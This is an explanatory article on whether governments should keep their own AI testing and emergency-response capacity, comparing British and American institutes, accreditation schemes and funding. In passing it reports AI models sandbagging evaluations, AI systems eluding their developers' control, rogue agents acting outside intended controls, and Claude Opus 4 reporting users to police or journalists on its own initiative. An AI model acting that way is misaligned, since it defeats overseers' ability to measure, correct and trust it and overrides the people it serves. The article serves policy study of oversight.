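# Should governments maintain their own AI capacity for safety testing and emergencies?

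## What public AI capacity means and which governments have it

Public AI capacity is the expertise, equipment and organisation that a government controls and can use to study AI, test it and deal with its failures. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which private companies build. Governments have to judge whether a new model gives too much help to someone planning an attack, and act if it causes damage. They can employ their own scientists for this work, buy it from others, or trust the developers to do it.

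In some older industries, the government does its own testing. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the looser arrangements for AI. Under President Biden, leading American developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new office in the Commerce Department. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

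British ministers have put more emphasis on the state's own abilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. AI agents are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, and coping with such an incident would take new expertise. On the same day, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Britain appointed factory inspectors in 1833. Narayan admitted that four inspectors were too few for thousands of mills, and there is the same worry about today's AI testing bodies.

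### Four kinds of capacity

A government can have testing staff and their methods, computing power, a research programme, or an emergency response team without having the other three.

A government has in-house capacity when it employs its own testing staff, who probe AI models, or controls the software and test problems they use. A government without in-house capacity can hire outside evaluators, which are companies or non-profits that belong to neither the developer nor the government. Its officials still have to specify the job, check the results and notice if the test was too easy. A government that can do this is an informed buyer. This takes fewer people than running a laboratory, but they need much the same skills.

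Public compute is computing power that a government owns or controls and allocates for public purposes. How much a tester needs depends on the model. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, and the tester sends requests to them. To test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the tester has to find hardware to run it on. Britain is buying such hardware, though for wider purposes than testing. The plan in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million for chips for the national AI supercomputer, including £150 million for chips that run finished models. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. A House committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security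 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A research programme keeps the tests useful by replacing those that models now pass easily and adding tests for new dangers. For example, the UK's testing body has built a set of tasks to catch early signs that a model can copy itself to other machines. Research can also produce safeguards, which testing alone cannot.

An emergency response team detects a failing or hostile AI system, contains it and restores what it has damaged. Such a team needs surge capacity, the ability to do far more work than usual at short notice. Britain announced a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit in its Budget of 28 October 2026. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes the unit's task as detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The United States has so far offered only guidance. *US Agencies Detail Incident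 Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported on 20 October that three federal agencies had published ten voluntary practices for organisations facing rogue AI agents. This guidance helps companies that have their own security staff, but it does not provide a team to send to an emergency.

### How an evaluation is run

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a government might test whether a new model could break into a small company's computer network without human help.

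Testers first need access to the model, and they need it before release if they want results before the public can use it. In Britain and America, pre-release access has depended largely on the developers' cooperation. The commercial version may refuse to attack anything, in which case the test would measure its refusals rather than its hacking ability. Testers interested in ability therefore ask for a version with the safeguards off. They can test the ordinary version separately to find out how easily a user could get around its safeguards.

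Next they build an imitation company network for the task. It is cut off from the internet and has a few machines, some realistic weaknesses and a secret file on the innermost machine. The model succeeds if it returns the contents of that file. A program can check this, which leaves little room for dispute. The testers may also record milestones, such as getting into the first machine or stealing a password, to tell a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

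Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model given one bare instruction will do worse than the same model with a command line, scanning tools, a place to keep notes and several hours to work. The testers vary the instructions, tools and time until further effort stops improving the results. If they stop too early, the score understates what a determined attacker would get from the model. A model may also deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the UK's testers have experimented with ways to detect this.

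Test scores are hard to interpret when they come from few attempts. If the model reaches the file in three attempts out of ten, its score is 30%, but a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60% would fit the result. Failures are even harder to interpret. Ten failures in a row do not rule out a model that gets in about one time in four, because a model with a 26% success rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of failing ten times running (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A hundred straight failures lower the highest success rate that would fit the result to about 3% per attempt, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts at that rate still has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Running the test more often takes time and money, and testers who get the model a few days before its release have little time.

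Before writing the report, careful testers read the record of what the model did. The model may have found the secret in a misplaced file, or failed because a tool was broken. The report then gives the model's version, the access, tools and time allowed, the number of successes and the uncertainty, often with a comparison to a human professional. It ends with a judgement about risk, which no program can mark. The developer can use the report to fix weaknesses, and ministers can use it to prepare. Whether the public sees it depends on the body that did the testing.

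### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished that department in July 2026. Responsibility for AISI then passed to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) places AISI close to the prime minister, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses Number 10. The business department took over AI investment and infrastructure, and the culture department took over cyber security. Responding to an AI emergency would probably require people from all three departments.

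In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for research grants. Its research includes cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, whether models can evade human control, and how models influence their users. AISI therefore has three of the four kinds of capacity in some form, though it shares the computers with other users.

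*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that by the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new ways to bypass a model's safeguards entirely. Another exercise, with the security company Grey Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that number is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how serious they were. Other governments, companies and universities have adopted AISI's free testing software, chiefly a toolkit called Inspect, and this may be better evidence of its standing.

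AISI has also done some emergency work. Beaumont mentions exercises and briefings with national security partners and across government to help teams coordinate faster in a crisis. In October 2026 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This is a start, but the decision two weeks later to fund a separate response unit suggests that ministers did not think AISI could handle emergencies as it stood.

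### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending, and he added the response unit in the Budget four days later. The table lists the main security items. The amounts come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), except the last, which Koopman reported.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
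| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing new AI systems, research, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance for diseases, medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
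| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to rogue AI systems |

Press totals of more than £600 million or £700 million for the package also include chip design and support for British start-ups. Even the £455 million in the table is a generous measure of safety capacity, because only £160 million of it, in the first and last rows, is for testing AI models or responding when they escape control. The rest is mostly for AI tools to use against diseases and hackers, which may be worth funding for other reasons.

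The AI Biosecurity Lab will operate as an independent non-profit outside government. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists its first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. These tasks do not include testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. In addition to the £100 million in public money, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Up to two thirds of the announced backing is therefore in-kind support from two developers whose models AISI tests.

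The Treasury did not say how many years the new £120 million or £100 million must last, though it did give periods for smaller items. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) notes that an institute studying the economics of AI will get £23 million over three years. Research on jobs will get £10 million a year. The length of time makes a large difference to AISI's annual budget. The government had already pledged AISI £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, enough for a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. If the extra £120 million covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual budget to about £106 million. If it is all spent in one year, it nearly triples the budget for that year only.

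### The American centre and its budget

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its job is to assess the safety of new AI models, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

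Published figures for the centre's budget differ, partly because some are appropriations, which let an agency spend money, and others are authorisations, which set out what Congress may later appropriate but provide no money themselves. For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre to spend. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it.

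In November ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That ratio roughly fits AISI's £66 million, so it excludes whatever the October package adds. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on the office that assesses their models. Staffing may be as limited as funding. The June bill would cap how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, and Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

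### Other governments

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, inside the directorate that handles digital policy. Unlike AISI and CAISSI, it is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act against suppliers of general-purpose models, and it can demand information that the British institute can only request. However, a regulator can have the legal right to examine a model but lack the skilled staff to do it well. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own AI security institute.

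Several other governments have placed the work within existing organisations. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within a public information technology agency, and Korea opened one that November within a state-funded electronics research institute. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada started an institute under its innovation ministry in November 2024, and Australia announced one a year later. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. Using a host institution saves time, but it also means an "institute" can be anything from a large laboratory to a small office that coordinates other people's work.

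AISI helped found a network through which some of these bodies compare their methods, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. People still disagree about who should test models. Some want every major state, or at least the richer ones, to keep a permanent government testing laboratory. Others would rather governments relied on outside evaluators, and some critics want less government testing of any kind. Still others think testing other people's models is too modest an aim, and want public compute and publicly controlled AI models.

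## The case for a permanent government testing laboratory

In the United States, people who want stricter rules for AI and people who want hardly any have both argued for a permanent government testing laboratory. Dean Ball, a policy writer who distrusts most AI regulation, made the case in early 2025 in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The new Trump administration had suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, and almost everyone at the Commerce Department's testing centre was a recent hire. Ball wanted to keep the centre and give it more money, because Ball considered measuring catastrophic risk "obviously a government function".

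A year later, Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, backed the centre on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from the more centrist Brookings, warned that companies would scare customers away if they rushed untrustworthy models to market without adequate review. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026) urged the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

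Supporters of a permanent government testing laboratory make five main arguments. Some are reasons for the government to employ its own scientists, while others are only reasons to fund testing publicly, which could be done through a university or a non-profit.

### What developers know and what they report

Developers know more about their models than anyone outside, and they have reasons to play down the risks. A government that relies on their reports will tend to underestimate the danger, so it needs test results from another source.

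*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, gives several examples of those reasons. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told to show initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to outsiders such as the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests showed that rival models sometimes did the same. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the findings might lead to lawsuits or regulation. Google had promised to report its models' abilities publicly, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a short safety document.

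These cases show that developers can suffer for being candid, though none involves a developer hiding a dangerous result. Ordinary commercial secrecy further limits what governments learn. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, points out that competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models inside the companies. Officials get infrequent briefings, which are usually general and sanitised.

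All this is a good reason to have a tester who does not work for the developer, but that tester need not work for the government. A publicly funded non-profit could also look for what a company had left out, if the company gave it access.

### Classified knowledge

Only people with access to classified information can grade some safety tests. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the government cannot share that knowledge freely. The government therefore has to run these tests itself, or at least control them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Egan and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis requires strong government expertise.

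Secrecy also affects where the tests can happen. Some require full access to a model's weights, its trained parameters, so the tester has to keep a copy of the model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to resist attacks by hostile states. It could be quite small, with an estimated 128 to 512 advanced chips cited in the memo, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But according to the memo, if the government can't build the facility in time, the laboratory will be unable to hold model weights safely and will have to forgo its most in-depth tests.

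Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a more general rule in nine inspection regimes, mostly American, that ranged from aircraft to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and checking a firm's claims cost a lot. In aviation, officials help to design the inspection, collect the evidence and judge it, while for radio devices they only supervise the private laboratories that collect and judge the evidence. The paper puts tests that need deep access to frontier models in the same class as aviation. It proposes that private firms, under public supervision, test models from the outside and audit companies' management and security. But its case studies record who inspects and don't measure how well the inspections work, so they can't show that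 the usual division of labour is the best one.

Of the five arguments, this one is the strongest for government control, but it covers only a small share of tests. It also leaves some room for outsiders, since American agencies already share classified material with federally funded research centres run by private organisations. Egan and colleagues would use these centres to "complement, rather than replace" the government's own experts. The secret work also doesn't have to happen in one place. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre leads "unclassified evaluations" and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. A country with nuclear weapons laboratories could do its secret AI tests there.

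### Hazards without a steady market

Businesses will pay to test the things they use. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to know whether an AI system can update health records reliably. The hospital is unlikely to pay to find out whether the same model could help a terrorist grow a pathogen, because an attack may never come and most of the victims would not be its patients. Private testers will therefore neglect rare but grave hazards unless somebody else pays. For this reason, the Institute for Progress wants a government team to produce "answers the market won't". It would assign few staff to testing general ability, which it thinks industry already does very well.

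Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the economics into a simple model. They treat a good benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, as a public good: once it exists, everyone can use the results, whoever paid for it. Suppose its producer earns only a fraction α of the value it creates for society. Society does best if spending on the test continues until

marginal social benefit = marginal cost,

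but the producer stops when

α × marginal social benefit = marginal cost.

If α is 0.2, the producer stops spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. Nobody knows the true value of α, and Esposito and Zhang list it as a question for future research. The result also holds for common hazards, but α is probably smaller for rare ones because fewer customers will pay for the answer.

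In Esposito and Zhang's model, the shortage of experts gets worse as AI improves, because few people can write questions hard enough to replace the ones that models now answer easily. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned more for this work than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is evidence that the experts are scarce, but it does little to show who should employ them.

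This kind of shortage calls for public money, and it doesn't matter much who does the testing. Esposito and Zhang themselves ask for "public or quasi-public investment" in institutes independent of the developers.

### Buying tests from others

Even a government with its own laboratory will buy some of its tests. It needs at least a few people who could have done the work themselves, because otherwise it can't judge the tests and has to take whatever the seller offers.

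Mahmood makes a similar argument about buying AI systems. In 2024 the American government's AI course for procurement staff had fewer than 15,000 registrations, while the Pentagon alone had 186,000 procurement staff. Regulators have the same difficulty. In Ball's hospital example, the state regulator tells the hospital to use AI well and write a report on how it will do so, but cannot explain what using it well would mean.

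A course may not be enough to teach someone to judge AI tests well. The record testers must read can run to hundreds of pages, according to the Institute for Progress. People learn what to look for by running evaluations. Stein and colleagues therefore advise public bodies to build their expertise by testing advanced models as well as reviewing others' tests.

This argument requires in-house staff, but perhaps not many. A dozen experienced people could check a contractor's work if they also ran enough tests of their own to stay in practice, though they could not test every new frontier model.

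### Hiring in an emergency

An AI emergency could develop in days, but governments take months to hire, so the experts must be in place beforehand. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that even the American government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A "Secret" security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and so cannot get a clearance at all.

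The Institute for Progress describes a recent case in which the US government was poorly prepared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had warned of this for over a year, but the White House still had to put together a task force in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. More testers might have given officials an earlier warning, but the agency would still have needed an agreement with Anthropic to get access.

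The Institute for Law & AI proposes that the government call on outside experts rather than employ everyone it might need. Most of the expertise is outside government, and keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with the private sector's would be prohibitively expensive. The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances and train together, and it also suggests contracts that keep outside specialists on call. Mahmood proposes a similar "Tech Force Reserve," whose members would keep their private jobs and could work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Somebody still has to choose and train these people and direct them in a crisis, which supports keeping a permanent core of government staff, though that core could be much smaller than the group it calls up.

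### What the laboratory would do

Most of these proposals would enlarge the existing American centre, at a cost of $26 million to $155 million a year, but they would give it rather different jobs.

| Proposal | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Tests for extreme risks, safety research, emergency warnings to the president | Voluntary agreements, with a study of whether it needs legal powers |
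| Institute for Progress | Building and running tests, tracking foreign models, advising officials, standards | None |
| Egan and colleagues | Leading the government's work on AI risk | Voluntary agreements, with a plan for compulsory testing if they fail |
| Mahmood | Security tests, technical help for agencies and companies, forecasts, standards | None; companies may send it confidential reports |
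| Hyperdimensional | Measuring catastrophic risk, giving private testers tools and guidelines | None |
| Stein and colleagues | Tests that need deep access, review of private testers | Guaranteed access, with possible links to enforcement |

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes the strongest emergency role for such a centre. The centre's director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risk and could call urgent meetings of the National Security Council's committees. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff.

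Mahmood would forbid the centre to work on diversity and inclusion, and would have it help American companies win the AI race and oppose foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. NIST already makes the centre industry's main point of contact and asks it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. These duties fit badly with the argument that developers have reasons to understate risk, because an office that promotes the companies' interests abroad may be reluctant to publish bad news about their models.

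### Testing and approving

A testing laboratory reports what a model can do, while an approving authority decides whether the developer may release it. Suppose testers find that a model breaks into a small company network in three attempts out of ten. The laboratory only has to report that result to the developer and to ministers. An approving authority also has to decide whether that rate is too high, weigh the danger against the model's benefits, and perhaps defend its decision in court.

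None of the American proposals would give the centre power to approve releases now. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that its lack of regulatory powers removes most of his political objections to it. There is also a practical reason to withhold this power, since the centre depends on developers' goodwill. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British and American testers with finding weaknesses in their safeguards. Companies might be less open with an office that could block their products, and they would have more reason to interfere with its tests. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gains more from influencing what a benchmark measures when more depends on the score.

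Advice can be useful even when the government cannot stop a release. Egan and colleagues observe that soon after a frontier model shows an ability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models have it too. Testing the first model gives officials time to strengthen computer networks or prepare medical defences before many more people can use that ability.

But under a voluntary system, a developer with a reason to understate risk has the same reason to keep the testers out. In late 2025 Egan and colleagues noted that the latest safety documents from Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to test models before release. Still, a company could withdraw from such an agreement just when its model became alarming.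 Testers need no agreement to examine an open-weight model, such as the Chinese GLM-5.2 that the American centre assessed in 2026, but they may not get the model before the public does.

Compulsory testing is a possible compromise, since a law could require developers to admit the testers but leave the release decision to the company. Egan and colleagues want the government to have a plan ready in case voluntary arrangements fail. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that President Biden used to make AI developers report to the government. President Trump ended that requirement, and the Act's authorisation lapsed in September 2025. The plan goes beyond compulsory testing, because developers could not release a model with dangerous abilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Someone would have to judge whether they were, which is very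 close to approving the release, and Egan and colleagues do not settle who that would be.

The five arguments are about what a government needs to know. The case for approval also depends on the premise that a developer would release a dangerous model even after the government had told the company, and perhaps the public, what the tests found.

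## The case for outside evaluators, and the case for less government testing

Two groups oppose a large government testing laboratory. One wants private organisations to test frontier models, while the government sets the standards and decides which organisations are qualified. The other thinks developers test their own models best, and fears that a government that tests models will eventually decide who may release them.

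### Reasons to use private evaluators

The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued in 2026 that "the federal government cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try." She wanted the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside AI companies and alert the authorities when a company fell short. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly want private auditors so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the government's expertise and speed.

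Some supporters also doubt that a federal laboratory could stay neutral. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They want Congress to create a clearinghouse to oversee private evaluators. But a partisan government could also favour friendly evaluators in accreditation, so the clearinghouse would need protection from the same pressure.

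In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a more ambitious plan, in which governments set the results they want and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. They note that legislatures are slow to turn laws into technical requirements, and that industry bodies are faster but weren't elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their plan, a government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and a private regulator might then build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools, though AISI's Inspect toolkit is at least one exception.

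### How an accreditation scheme works

The proposals involve roughly the same steps. The government, or a body it supervises, sets standards and accredits evaluators that can apply them. An accredited evaluator then examines each developer's models and precautions and reports what it finds. An evaluator that does poor work loses its accreditation.

The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organizations". Each applicant would submit its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

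Any developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations. The evaluator would see unredacted records and interview staff. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials read it. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. If the evaluator found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

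An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning. Injured people could sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct, so the risk of losing its licence would be its main reason to be careful. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees on 23 July.

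The proposals differ most in who chooses the evaluator. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. The clearinghouse would avoid the problem by assigning an auditor to each audit.

| Proposal | Who accredits | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
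|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in to a fee |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer | The developer |
| Hadfield and Clark | Each government | The developer | The developer |
| Brundage and colleagues | An accreditation programme, with a separate body to oversee auditors | The developer, on standard terms | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the developer |

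The clearinghouse's fee is optional, which weakens the scheme. A developer with something to hide could stay out unless its customers or the law required an audit.

Accreditation also can't give an evaluator more access than the developer allows or the law requires. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two. Government testers have the same difficulty when they depend on the developer for information.

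### Paying evaluators to be careful

An evaluator that developers pay has a reason to please them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, warned that private regulators might help their customers cheat. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to work out how a government could pay private regulators to resist this temptation.

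In the model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit of money on good tests, while a careless one spends nothing and never catches unsafe developers. Developers can see which kind of regulator they have. If the careful regulator's tests are good enough, developers behave safely under that regulator and unsafely under the careless one.

Suppose the government pays a bounty, g, for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. The careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns

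0 − 1 = −1,

while the careless one earns 0. Regulators learn to be careless, and developers go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues recommend paying g to every regulator except those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The careful regulator then earns g − 1 and the careless one still earns 0, so being careful pays whenever g is greater than 1.

This depends on the government noticing when a regulator misses something. If officials notice with probability q, a careless regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time and earns (1 − q)g on average. Being careful then pays only if

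g − 1 > (1 − q)g, which simplifies to qg > 1.

If g is 2, officials must notice more than half of the misses. The real numbers are unknown, but a government that notices few misses would have to pay a lot to keep its regulators honest.

In simulations by Bova and colleagues, private regulators struck a better balance between preventing disasters and avoiding delays to harmless projects than a government that regulated developers directly. But they describe private regulation as a complement to the government's own capacity to monitor AI, and the way they prefer to pay private regulators requires that capacity to be strong.

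### The staff needed to accredit others

Officials can't tell that an evaluator has missed something unless they know what a competent one would have found. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence when new technology made its methods obsolete, so somebody would have to follow the technology closely enough to know when that had happened. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check an evaluator's findings. Officials would still have to choose the experts and decide between conflicting assessments.

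Financial auditing is a common model for these schemes. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. But accountants have long-established rules to audit against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI evaluations that reliably measure what testers want as "notoriously difficult to construct", and finds little agreement on the key risks. An accrediting body would therefore have to help develop the standards it applies, which would require people with recent experience of running tests.

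Accreditation may also save less work than its supporters hope. In the early version of their plan, Hadfield and Clark imagined a government overseeing 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But far fewer companies develop frontier models. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act covers only a "handful of companies". The government might therefore have to check almost as many evaluators as there are developers.

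There may also be too few good evaluators. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market for checking AI systems, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. That count covers AI assurance in general, so it doesn't show how many could test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers wouldn't have to hire an evaluator until at least a year after the first suitable one got its licence, and would never have to if none qualified.

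The bill would also leave a large value judgement to private evaluators, who would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make choices of this kind.

Outside evaluators could still do most of the routine testing while a smaller public team set standards and repeated some of the tests. The interface *Position Statement*, from a European think tank, recommends that European governments fund a market for outside assessments and at the same time consider creating or expanding their own testing bodies.

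### A chemistry test built by a company and the government

The American centre has already tried sharing the work. In February 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and private customers. The first product was DualChem, which tests whether models give dangerous help with chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its experience of building tests.

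Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, because the process for making a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers.

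Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score like that is about four percentage points. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

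These results are useful, but they don't show how much one of these models would help a beginner make a chemical weapon. To estimate that, someone has to combine the scores with knowledge of which steps are hardest and what the model's answers leave out. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must do this analysis and make the policy decisions.

Fenkell also said that Scale could easily build similar tests in any area the government cared about, but the first one appeared 20 months after the company announced the partnership. The delay may have had many causes, including the reorganisation of the government's centre. Still, this example offers little evidence that using a private company makes testing fast.

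### The case for relying on developers

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry alone. Hadfield and Clark note that by 2024 he favoured a regulatory market of AI testing companies. Others still think developers should do most of the testing and decide when to ask for help.

Developers have large practical advantages in testing their own models. They have the weights and training records, and they employ the people who built the model. They can test it throughout development and fix a problem the same week, whereas outsiders may get access only shortly before release. Outsiders can still be useful for work the developer cannot easily do. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends them in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) for specialist subjects, for busy periods of testing, and for checking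 a developer's conclusions by other methods.

Supporters of a voluntary system can also point to its results. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the free-market James Madison Institute wants to build on this cooperation, and supports a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share any model with important new abilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to prepare for new threats without Congress having to pass a law.

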